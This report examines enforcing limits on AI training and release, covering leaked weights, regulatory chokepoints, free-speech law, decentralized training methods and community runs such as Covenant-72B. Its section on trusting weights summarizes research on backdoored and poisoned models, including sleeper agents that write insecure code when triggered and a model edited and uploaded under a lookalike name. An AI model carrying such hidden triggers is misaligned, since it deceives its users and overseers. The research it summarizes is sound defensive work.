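In late January 2024, a Hugging Face user called Miqu Dev uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model without saying who had made it. It did well on informal tests, and users suspected from its answers that it came from Mistral. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2, and said the leaked copy carried a watermark. He evidently knew roughly where the leak had come from, so Mistral may have known who the uploader was even though the public did not.

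Meta and Mistral, two well-funded companies, had therefore paid for the training. Meta used about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, and Mistral then added its own training.

Mistral doesn't seem to have asked for the model's removal, so Miqu doesn't show whether takedown requests work. Mensch only suggested on the download page that the uploader might credit the company. The files stayed on Hugging Face, and users built and shared many variants. Miqu does show that a leak can give users less than the developer has. Miqu Dev had posted only compressed versions, which are good enough for running a model but less suitable for training it further. Users also had an old model while Mistral moved on to better ones.

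### Image models after the Civitai ban

In May 2025 Civitai, a large site for sharing image-generating models, banned models made to depict real people. People had used many of these models to make sexual images of women without the women's consent. Civitai acted under pressure from its payment processors, not on the order of a court or regulator.

Most of the banned files were small add-ons that adapt a general image model to one person's appearance. A hobbyist can make one on a home computer, but it works only with a base model from a company such as Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, which has done the expensive training.

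Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute had counted almost 35,000 add-ons of this kind, mostly on Civitai, with nearly 15 million downloads. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the removed files to Hugging Face. If the two counts are comparable, about one in seven had reappeared there. Others probably survive on private drives and smaller sites, but some may have vanished. Copies of a leading language model are much more likely to last than copies of an obscure add-on, because more people would care enough to keep them.

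In all three cases, copies remained available after the developer or host lost control of them. But companies working openly and legally had trained every model those copies depended on. If a compute cap ended that training, leakers would have only older models to share, plus whatever secret projects or developers in non-party states produced.

### Where governments could control distribution

Khawam argues that export controls can still work once weights are public, but only if they target the right chokepoints. For an open-weight model, the most obvious are the sites that host the files, the cloud companies that run the model for customers, and the businesses that use it.

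Hosting sites are the easiest to police, because most people look for models on a few of them and the operators can delete a file in minutes. However, users can turn to torrents or to a site in another country. Stricter rules would also burden developers who release models lawfully. If export controls required them to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, this would destroy the core of open access, according to a Just Security article that opposes such controls.

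Cloud providers matter more as models grow. Analysts cited by Voice of America say most companies would struggle to run a model as large as Kimi K3 themselves. Much of the use of Chinese models already passes through intermediaries. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models accounted for about 61 per cent of the tokens processed on OpenRouter, a platform that sends customers' requests to many models. That figure excludes use by companies that run models on their own machines.

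The K3 licence makes Moonshot's model easier to control because it requires a company that sells access to the model and has more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Webster and Xu point out that the US government could block such an agreement as a transaction with a foreign adversary, or by putting Moonshot on a sanctions list. They contrast this with a plain download, which Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, thinks the law might exempt as a transfer of information. An anonymous publisher has no contracts for a government to block, so officials would have to regulate the cloud companies directly.

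Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that the US Commerce Department could use its existing programme for securing information technology supply chains to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models. The department used the programme against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024 and against Chinese technology in internet-connected cars in 2025. Both measures depended on knowing that a product came from a company under Russian or Chinese jurisdiction, which an anonymous release hides.

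A list of approved models would avoid this problem, because it would exclude any model that nobody had submitted for testing. Just Security proposes a milder approach, in which the government would work with developers on testing standards, cloud providers and large customers would adopt them voluntarily, and federal contracts would later require them. Even this would be a big change for cloud providers. Microsoft states in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly, including Chinese open-weight models, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and it leaves customers to assess their safety.

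Large business users are probably easier to deter than individuals, since they have lawyers and auditors and could lose government contracts. The Trump administration could make American companies drop Chinese models without an outright ban, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). One of its sources expects procurement rules, threats of Entity List designations and public pressure to have a slower but more lasting effect. The White House had earlier considered an order that would have let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches, but officials who opposed more regulation blocked it.

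Companies can avoid the cloud by running models themselves. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in to its systems in July 2026, the safety guardrails of leading closed models blocked the analysis because it involved real attack commands. As Uren describes, Hugging Face then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2 on its own hardware. A ban on public cloud hosting would not have prevented this, but a ban on business use would have covered it, and a company with hundreds of employees could not easily hide a violation.

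A ban on hosting or using unapproved models would therefore probably end most commercial use in party states, even if downloads continued. Such a ban would face considerable political resistance. When the administration considered restricting Chinese models, 179 AI companies signed a letter against limits on open weights, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them, according to another Just Security article. Google and Amazon are also two of the cloud providers that would have to enforce a ban.

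Such a ban would have little effect on everyone else. An American measure binds only American companies and citizens, as Notebookcheck points out. Users elsewhere could lose an American cloud provider but not the model. A treaty would cover more countries, but firms in countries outside it could still run the weights and sell access over the internet, unless member countries blocked the traffic. Individuals in member countries could run the smaller models at home. Controlling hosts and businesses could therefore stop an industry from forming around an illegal model, but could not stop a small group with its own copy and hardware from using the model.

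### Whether users can trust the weights

Users who download unattributed weights cannot easily tell whether someone has altered them. Nobody can read a model's billions of weights, as a programmer reads source code, to see what the model will do. A hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, can confirm that two copies are identical, so researchers with legitimate access to LLaMA could compare a leaked copy with their own. If a model has never had a named publisher, users have no trusted original to compare with their copy.

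In 2023 the French start-up Mithril Security showed that a change to a model might be hard to notice. It edited an open model to say that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name almost identical to the original developer's. The model's score on a standard test hardly changed. Mithril changed only one fact, but someone could make more dangerous changes.

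In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere reported that they had trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. A user who tested such a model only with prompts that gave the year as 2023 would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic researchers later found that simple measurements of the models' internal activity could reveal when they were about to misbehave, but the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves and knew what to look for. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains certain simple kinds of model can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find, even with full access to the weights.

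Models from named publishers can carry these risks too. Just Security reports that the security company CrowdStrike found DeepSeek-R1 up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. But users know who made DeepSeek-R1, so they can ask the company for an explanation and take the finding into account when they consider its next model.

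Anonymous developers can earn some trust over time. TrueCrypt, an encryption program whose developers never revealed their names, was popular for a decade. In 2014 they suddenly abandoned it and warned that it might contain unfixed security problems. Independent auditors finished reviewing its source code the next year and found no deliberate backdoor. Auditors of an anonymous AI model would have only its weights and behaviour to study, so they could offer much weaker assurance. Many hobbyists would accept that risk, but a bank or hospital probably would not, even if the law allowed it.

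### Whether US law protects publication as speech

In the United States, a release limit might conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A treaty would not avoid the problem, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that international agreements cannot override constitutional rights.

The main precedent is *Bernstein v. United States*, from the dispute over encryption exports in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. The State Department refused permission for both its source code and the academic paper describing it. Bernstein sued, and according to an essay in Lawfare, a district court held that the code, like the paper, was speech. The licensing rule was therefore an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before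 publishing.

The Bernstein case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. A panel of a federal appeals court agreed with Bernstein in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its export rules, and the larger group never ruled.

Whether the reasoning extends to weights is also debatable. Programmers can read one another's source code and use it to explain ideas, whereas people normally use weights to run a model rather than to learn what its developer thinks. The same essay therefore rejects a general right to distribute weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* reaches a similar conclusion about SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The article was written by people who disagreed about whether the bill was good policy but agreed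 that the free-speech case against it was "quite weak".

A third Lawfare essay argues that language models are models of expressive activity and have a strong claim to count as "pure speech", though it concedes that the claim is contestable. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, and a government would have to show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. One argument for the claim is that people cannot read the numbers in a digital music file any more than they can read a model's weights, yet the law protects music. The comparison is imperfect because a music file plays the same song each time, while a model can write a poem or help someone break into a computer.

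Courts might accept that publishing weights is partly speech and still allow limits aimed at what the weights let people do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges agreed that the program was speech, but decided that the order targeted its function rather than any ideas it expressed. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) examines this distinction between function and expression for AI models.

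In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections without waiting for the courts to decide. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, provides a model in American law. The Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, to go to court themselves if they wanted to stop a film, and to prove that the law did not protect it. An AI licensing office under similar rules could still refuse a dangerous release, but it could not block a release by leaving the application unanswered.

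Rules against anonymous release could face a separate legal challenge. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. If weights count as speech, a law requiring every model publisher to give their name would also need a strong justification. Rules on how much computing power companies use for training, or which models they run in their businesses, would be easier to defend in court because they apply mainly to conduct.

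## How a model is trained over the internet

A community that wants to train a new model has to use whatever chips its members own, which may be in homes, university labs and small data centres on several continents. The main technical obstacle is that ordinary training requires chips to exchange far more data than an internet connection can carry.

### The bandwidth problem

Training corrects a model's weights in a very large number of small steps. At each step, the model predicts the next token at each position in a batch of text, and the training software measures the error in these predictions, called the loss. The software then calculates the gradient, a list with one number per weight showing how a small change in that weight would affect the loss. An optimizer uses the gradient to adjust the weights.

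To use many chips at once, developers usually give each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different part of the batch. After every step, the groups average their gradients so that all the copies change in the same way, which requires each group to send and receive one number per weight. Home broadband is too slow for this, unlike the cables in a data centre.

A calculation in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives an idea of the gap. It assumes a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second (Mbps) and a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. If each number takes up 32 bits, sending a gradient and receiving the average takes

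2 × 671 × 10⁹ × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10⁶ bits per second) ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

DeepSeek trained its model on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million, or roughly 235,000 steps. At 8 days per step, communication alone would take more than 5,000 years. By the same calculation, keeping each step to ten minutes would limit the model to about 600 million parameters.

### DiLoCo: synchronizing less often

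Nodes can save most of this traffic by training separately for a while before they compare results. Researchers had already used this idea to train small models on data spread across mobile phones. At Google DeepMind, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it to language models. Their method works in rounds:

1. Every node starts with a copy of the same weights, θ.
2. Each node trains its copy on its own share of the data for H steps, without contacting the others.
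3. Each node subtracts its new weights from those it started with. The difference is its pseudo-gradient.
4. The nodes exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them.
5. An outer optimizer uses the average to update the shared weights, and the next round starts from the result.

With k nodes, the update is

Δᵢ = θ_old − θᵢ

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_k) ÷ k

m_new = β × m_old + Δ

θ_new = θ_old − α × (Δ + β × m_new)

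Here θᵢ is the weights of node i after its H steps, and Δᵢ is its pseudo-gradient. The momentum, m, is a running total of past updates that is multiplied by β each round, and α sets the size of the outer step. The DeepMind team found α = 0.7 and β = 0.9 worked well.

Suppose two nodes start with a weight of 1.00, and one finishes the first round at 0.90 and the other at 0.80. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.20, which average 0.15. Averaging the two copies would give a weight of 0.85. With the DeepMind settings, the outer optimizer subtracts 0.7 × (0.15 + 0.9 × 0.15), or about 0.20, so the new weight is 0.80. Momentum moves the weight further in the direction that both nodes moved it.

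A pseudo-gradient has as many numbers as an ordinary gradient, so each exchange is as large as before. But a run of N steps needs N ÷ H exchanges instead of N, so total communication falls by a factor of H. With H = 500, the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example become about ten.

Douillard and colleagues tested the method on a model with 150 million parameters, using eight nodes and H = 500. They measured perplexity, which is derived from the loss and is better when lower. DiLoCo reached 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 of an ordinary run that used the same computing and synchronized at every step. A run that spent the same computing on eight times as many steps reached 14.72, but it took eight times as long. DiLoCo therefore saves time and communication but uses computing less efficiently than the longer run.

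Nodes can synchronize even less often with a small loss in model quality. In the same tests, raising H from 50 to 1,000 cut communication to a twentieth and increased perplexity by only 2.9 per cent.

For very large models, DiLoCo alone still needs a fast connection. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) used simulations to estimate the connection speed needed to keep chips computing half the time. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, ordinary training needed about 324 gigabits per second, DiLoCo with H = 100 needed 4.3, and DiLoCo with H = 300 needed 1.7. Even 1.7 gigabits per second is nearly 30 times the upload speed of Epoch AI's home connection. The simulation assumed powerful nodes that finish a step in 20 seconds; slower nodes would need less bandwidth because they take longer to produce each update.

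A later version of the method, described in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025), spreads the traffic out by dividing the model into three-layer fragments and synchronizing one fragment at a time. For a 24-layer model, this cuts peak traffic to an eighth. The nodes also keep training while an update is in transit, and they send only four bits per weight.

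In a test with a model of 1 billion parameters, two nodes using Streaming DiLoCo reached the same loss as ordinary training while exchanging 400 times less data. The team estimated that the longest run would take 8.75 hours over a link of 1 gigabit per second. Ordinary training would take 1,097 hours over the same link, or 6.75 hours if communication took no time. This evidence is limited because a community would have many more than two nodes.

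### SparseLoCo: sending smaller updates

Nodes can also shrink each message. Quantization rounds each number so that it takes fewer bits. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Both methods discard information, so nodes often combine them with error feedback, in which each node records what it left out and adds it to its next update.

Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, combined all of this with DiLoCo's infrequent exchanges and called the result SparseLoCo. Two of the four researchers work at Covenant AI, the start-up that organised Covenant-72B, a decentralized run that used the method to train a model with 72 billion parameters. In each round, node i calculates

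aᵢ = β × eᵢ + Δᵢ

sᵢ = Q(Top-k(aᵢ))

eᵢ,new = aᵢ − sᵢ

Here eᵢ is the record of unsent changes, which is multiplied by β each round. Top-k keeps the k largest values, Q rounds them, and sᵢ is the message the node sends. Every node then averages the messages and subtracts α times the average from the shared weights.

For example, suppose a node can send only one of three changes: 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. It sends the 0.9 and records the other two. In the next round its new changes are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. The node multiplies the recorded changes by β = 0.95 and adds them to the new ones, which gives 0.1, 0.585 and 0.29, so it sends the second value. If a weight changes slowly but steadily, its changes add up until the node sends them.

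When Sarfi and colleagues simply added Top-k to DiLoCo, the model got much worse. They suspect that DiLoCo's outer momentum kept repeating the few large changes that nodes had sent, until these outweighed everything else. SparseLoCo therefore has no outer momentum. The record of unsent changes seems to replace it, since the record also accumulates changes over several rounds.

In a test with a 512-million-parameter model and eight nodes, SparseLoCo sent about 3 per cent of the values at two bits each. It reached a loss of 2.70, compared with 2.76 for DiLoCo and 2.69 for ordinary training. Each message was 17 megabytes instead of DiLoCo's 512. When nodes sent randomly chosen values instead of the largest, the loss rose to 2.98. With one bit per value instead of two, it rose to 4.79, which means the model had barely learned anything.

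Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, report the settings for the much larger run. Nodes trained for 30 steps per round, with β = 0.95. The outer step α was 1 for most of the run, and the team lowered it to 0.65 when progress stalled near the end. The software divided each table of weights into blocks of 64 × 64, or 4,096 weights, and sent the 64 largest changes from each block. Each change took two bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block, since 12 bits can distinguish 4,096 positions. Compared with sending every value at 32 bits, the compression was

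(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

Because of this and the 30 steps between exchanges, a node uploaded about 4,400 times less data than in Epoch AI's example. With the same settings, a node training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 at 60 Mbps would take about 41 minutes to upload each update and about 220 days to upload all the updates in the run. It would also have to download every other node's updates.

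In each round, Covenant-72B nodes computed for 20 minutes and then communicated for about 70 seconds, so their chips were busy about 94.5 per cent of the time. INTELLECT-1, an earlier run by Prime Intellect, trained a much smaller model using DiLoCo with 8-bit values, and its chips were busy about 82 per cent of the time.

Lidin and colleagues give connection limits of 110 Mbps for uploads and 500 Mbps for downloads, which are hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds. By their settings, an update would be about 2 gigabytes and take over two minutes to upload at 110 Mbps. A node then has to download up to 19 more updates of the same size. The times would roughly fit if the limits were in megabytes rather than megabits per second, which would make them eight times faster. If so, the run relied on much better connections than most homes have.

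Even so, bandwidth alone probably wouldn't keep a community below the compute cap in the MIRI draft. INTELLECT-1 used about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that sending a quarter of the values at four bits each would have let the same connections support a model eight times larger. A model that size would usually also get eight times as much data, so the run would use 64 times as much computing, or about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is four times the proposed cap. Covenant-72B has since compressed its updates much more heavily. The organisers of any such run would still have to find the chips.

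### Splitting the model across nodes

With DiLoCo or SparseLoCo, every node has to hold the whole model. According to Douillard and colleagues, training usually requires 12 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights and the inner optimizer's records. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes could therefore hold a model of at most about 2 billion parameters, while a model with 72 billion needs about 860 gigabytes.

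This is why each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Eight B200s have roughly the computing power of 18 H100s, so a single participant would exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 16 for undeclared clusters.

People with smaller machines can take part if the organisers split the model itself. In pipeline parallelism, each node holds a few consecutive layers. The first node runs a piece of text through its layers and sends the results, called activations, to the next node, which does the same. After the last node finishes, the nodes pass gradients back along the chain and each updates its own layers. One missing node interrupts the chain. SWARM, a method Max Ryabinin and colleagues published in 2023, assigns several nodes to each group of layers and redirects work when one fails.

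Slow links delay the training of larger models relatively less. A layer mainly multiplies a list of n numbers by an n × n table of weights. Doubling n quadruples the multiplications but only doubles the length of the list that the node passes on, so a node with wider layers does more computing for every bit it sends.

DiLoCo similarly benefits from larger models when nodes communicate while they compute, because the nodes have more time to finish each exchange. In simulations by Douillard and colleagues, Streaming DiLoCo needed between 1 and 5 gigabits per second to keep chips busy 95 per cent of the time, for models of both 1 billion and 100 billion parameters. Ordinary training needed 100 gigabits per second for the smaller model and 300 for the larger.

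The absolute amounts of data are still large. Covenant-72B's layers are 8,192 numbers wide. At 16 bits per number, passing one token between two nodes would take about 131,000 bits, so a 60 Mbps connection could carry about 460 tokens a second. A single chain would need almost 70 years to process a trillion tokens, even without counting the gradients that travel back.

The start-up Pluralis Research compresses the activations. Its Protocol Models method forces each layer's activations into a small subspace, so a much shorter list of coordinates can describe them. The sender transmits only the coordinates, and the receiver reconstructs the activations from them. Epoch AI reports that this makes activations up to 100 times smaller and that Pluralis has used it to train models with about 8 billion parameters, including one trained with volunteers. With 100-fold compression, the 70 years in the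 example would become about eight months.

The training method also affects who can release the model. Every DiLoCo node has a complete copy of the weights after each round, so any participant can publish them. In a pipeline, each participant has only some of the layers, so someone must collect them all before the model can be released.

### Reinforcement learning on scattered machines

Developers now do much of their post-training with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. The model writes several answers to the same problem, such as a math question, and a program scores them. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

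Writing the answers takes more chip time than updating the weights, and it is easy to divide among machines that never contact one another. Each machine needs a copy of the weights, a set of problems and a way to send text back. An answer of 10,000 tokens takes up tens of kilobytes. The weights of a model with 32 billion parameters at 16 bits each take up about 64 gigabytes, which a machine with a 500 Mbps connection would need about 17 minutes to download.

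A machine can keep generating answers while it downloads new weights because asynchronous reinforcement learning still works when the weights in use are slightly outdated. According to Epoch AI, machines often use a version of the model that is two to five updates old while the training nodes prepare the next one.

Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-2 with more than 800 nodes. Its software discarded any group of answers that all received the same score, since such a group doesn't show which answer to prefer. More answers were therefore needed for each update. The machines writing answers used four times as much computing power as those updating the weights.

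This kind of training suits a community better than training from scratch, but it depends on an existing model and on tasks that a program can score. INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had trained and published. Prime Intellect then trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, centrally. Epoch AI expects the experience to help with larger decentralized runs, but the move to centralized training suggests that a developer with access to a large cluster will prefer to use it.

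### The cost of adding nodes

DiLoCo becomes less efficient as more nodes join, because separate copies of the model drift apart and their changes interfere with one another when the nodes average them. In the original tests, going from 8 nodes to 64 used eight times as much computing but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

Charles and colleagues measured the effect more carefully. They trained models of seven sizes with one, two, four and eight nodes, and gave every model of the same size the same amount of data. At 2.4 billion parameters, the loss was 2.351 with eight nodes and 2.326 with ordinary training.

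Making up that difference of about 1.1 per cent takes far more than 1.1 per cent extra computing, because loss falls very slowly as models grow. In their results for ordinary training, loss is proportional to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters, so the model would have to be about 1.12 times larger. They trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger model would also need 1.12 times as much data, and training it would take 1.12², or about 1.25, times as much computing. For a model with 90 million parameters, the same calculation gives about 1.9 times as much computing.

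Epoch AI cites these results for its estimate that going from one node to eight is equivalent to losing a factor of 1.5 in computing. It then extrapolates to 10,000 nodes and gets a factor of about 6. It doesn't show the working, but the figure follows if every eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the cost by 1.5. Since 10,000 is about 8^4.43, the total is

1.5^4.43 ≈ 6

The estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates from 8 nodes, the most that Charles and colleagues tried, to more than a thousand times as many. Different ways of fitting the same data also give different answers. One formula they fitted makes loss proportional to N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116, where M is the number of nodes. This implies that efficiency falls by a factor of 1.6 at 8 nodes and almost 9 at 10,000. Another formula, with M in the exponent of N, predicted held-out results better, and it would imply that efficiency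 collapses long before 10,000 nodes.

Tests with more nodes are also less encouraging. Sarfi and colleagues trained a model with 512 million parameters on up to 32 nodes, with 50 steps between exchanges. Ordinary training gave a loss of 2.69. The loss with DiLoCo rose from 2.81 at 8 nodes to 2.93 at 32, and the loss with the best SparseLoCo settings rose from 2.78 to 2.88. Converting these losses in the same way gives a factor of about 6 for DiLoCo and 4 for SparseLoCo at only 32 nodes. The conversion is rough because the two teams used different data and training settings.

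| Nodes | Epoch AI's 1.5 per eightfold increase | Formula from Charles and colleagues | DiLoCo tests by Sarfi and colleagues, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 8.8 | Not tested |

A large run could do better than the last column suggests, for two reasons. First, the penalty shrinks as models grow. At 10 billion parameters, Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo with two nodes slightly outperformed ordinary training, and with four nodes its loss was only 0.3 per cent higher. They did not test eight nodes at that size. Second, organisers can choose a few large nodes instead of many small ones. Covenant-72B combined updates from at most 20 participants per round, each with a powerful machine. The penalty would probably be much larger for a run on 10,000 home computers.

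### Unreliable and dishonest contributors

DiLoCo copes fairly well when volunteers switch off their computers or lose their connections. When Douillard and colleagues simulated a network in which each node had a 50 per cent chance of failing to send its update in any round, perplexity rose by only 2.1 per cent. They also varied the number of nodes during training. The quality of the final model depended on the total amount of computing, with little difference between runs that gained nodes and runs that lost them.

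The Covenant-72B training run had spare participants to cover absences. On average, about 24 were sending updates, and the software used updates from about 17 of them. Participants exchanged updates through online storage run by the company Cloudflare rather than connecting to one another directly.

Dishonest contributors are harder to handle. Participants in Covenant-72B earned rewards through a blockchain called Bittensor, so some might try to collect them without doing any training. Others might want to sabotage the model. INTELLECT-1 admitted only approved participants, which avoided much of this risk, but anyone with suitable hardware could join Covenant-72B.

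Its organisers relied on a checking system called Gauntlet. A validator measures the model's loss on a small sample of text, applies one participant's update, and measures the loss again. A useful update should lower the loss. Testing every update this way would take a lot of computation, so the validator tests only some participants in each round and keeps a long-term ranking of them all. It also runs quick checks on every participant, such as whether they are working from the current version of the model.

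Gauntlet also checks for copying. Each participant receives specific data to train on, and an honest update should improve the model more on that data than on other text. If the reverse is true, the participant may have copied someone else's update or trained on the wrong data, and the validator gives a negative score. Finally, the software rescales updates relative to their median size so that nobody can dominate the average by submitting very large changes.

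Reinforcement learning needs a different check, because contributors send answers instead of changes to the weights. A program can check whether an answer is correct but not whether the right model generated it. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect required contributors to send a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations with each answer. A checker can run the finished answer through the model and compare fingerprints, which is much quicker than generating the answer again.

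These methods are better at catching laziness than careful sabotage. Gauntlet tests whether an update improves the model's prediction of ordinary text, so an update that does this and also plants a hidden backdoor could pass.

Training runs over the internet also leave some control at the centre. Anyone could help train Covenant-72B, but the run depended on a validator to select the updates and a commercial company to store them. Participants could see where others kept their updates, and an inspector could have joined like anyone else. A community breaking a compute cap would therefore have good reason to admit only people it trusted, which would limit how many chips it could gather.

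## What community training runs have produced

Covenant-72B, from March 2026, is the largest model that independent contributors have trained from scratch over the internet and published. Its organisers compare it with Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. The other runs have mostly produced much smaller models or improved a model that a company had already trained.

The training compute figures in the table below come from the usual formula. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. The MMLU scores come from Lidin and colleagues, who tested all the published models in the same way, without showing them worked examples first.

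| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Contributors and hardware | Open to outsiders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Nov 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 nodes at once, with 112 H100s | No | MMLU 32.7 |
| INTELLECT-2 | May 2025 | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning on an existing model | No firm figure | More than 800 nodes | Yes | Small gains over the starting model |
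| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants | No | MMLU 24.2 |
| Node0-7.5B | Sept 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | Over 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs | Yes | Test of the system |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 participants at once, each with at least eight B200s | Yes | MMLU 67.1 |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 contributor nodes, plus Pluralis's own | Yes | Loss close to a centralized run |

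None of the models trained from scratch reached the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in the MIRI draft. All except Node0-7.5B exceeded 10²² FLOP, so under that draft they would have needed the inspectors' approval.

### INTELLECT-1 and Consilience

INTELLECT-1 scored lower than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran, though the gap was 2 points or less on four of them. Meta used about 40 per cent more computing to train its model, so INTELLECT-1 was a respectable first attempt.

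The American start-up Nous Research trained Consilience on a network called Psyche, using nearly five times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 had used. Yet Consilience scored lower on all seven tests, and no better than guessing on MMLU. We can't tell from this comparison whether the data, the training method or something else caused the lower scores. Lidin and colleagues also tested only a checkpoint of Consilience, from a run they described as still going on.

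Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* presents Consilience mainly as proof that the company could train a large model over ordinary internet connections. Nous then turned to other projects, including post-training a model from the Chinese company ByteDance.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI practised on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters before attempting one with 72 billion, according to Templar Research's *Checkpoint One*. It planned to train the larger model on at least 1.2 trillion tokens but used about 1.1 trillion. Almost all of these were web text, but the last 14 billion came from a better mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics.

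At one point fewer people took part than the team had expected, so it had to lengthen the training schedule. At least 70 accounts contributed over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues call this a minimum because accounts can change hands. But one owner could also have controlled several, so the number of people is uncertain.

The participants' chips were computing for 94.5 per cent of the time, but they were not working at 94.5 per cent of their full speed. In each 20-minute round, a participant trained on 30 batches of 192 passages, each 2,048 tokens long, or about 11.8 million tokens. By the usual formula, its speed was

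6 × 72 × 10⁹ × 11.8 × 10⁶ ÷ 1,200 seconds ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

Eight B200s have a theoretical peak of about 18 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so they were running at roughly 24 per cent of it. A well-run central cluster might reach 40 per cent.

Anyone could join in principle, but in practice participants had to own or rent data-centre hardware. Nvidia's own server with eight B200s can draw about 14 kilowatts, as much as nine or ten portable heaters. Renting a machine of this kind costs about $50 an hour, according to *Orion-100B* by Cruz, who works on a competing project. At the pace above, the run needed about 5,500 rounds, or 80 days without interruption. One participant who stayed for the whole run would have paid nearly $100,000, and the 17 or so whose updates counted would together have paid about $1.6 million. These requirements make it hard to accept the account in BlockEden.xyz's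 *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run*, in which a few dozen anonymous people trained the model on home internet connections.

Lidin and colleagues compare the result with K2, a fully open model from the LLM360 research project, and Meta's Llama 2 70B, both trained in central clusters. The two ARC tests consist of school science questions, and the four tests below them mostly measure common sense.

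| | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven tests and Llama 2 on two, and it was usually close on the others. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled. They suspect that differences in data and training recipes, rather than the internet connections, explain the lower scores. Those differences could also explain the higher scores, because Covenant AI could use better public datasets than Meta had in 2023.

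The team also made a chat version by fine-tuning the model on 14.8 billion tokens. It scored 26.3 on a test of competition mathematics, against 19.1 for K2's chat version and 10.7 for Llama 2's. It did worse than K2 on school-level word problems, scoring 63.9 against 79.0. These results are weaker evidence about community training, because the team did the fine-tuning separately from the decentralized run.

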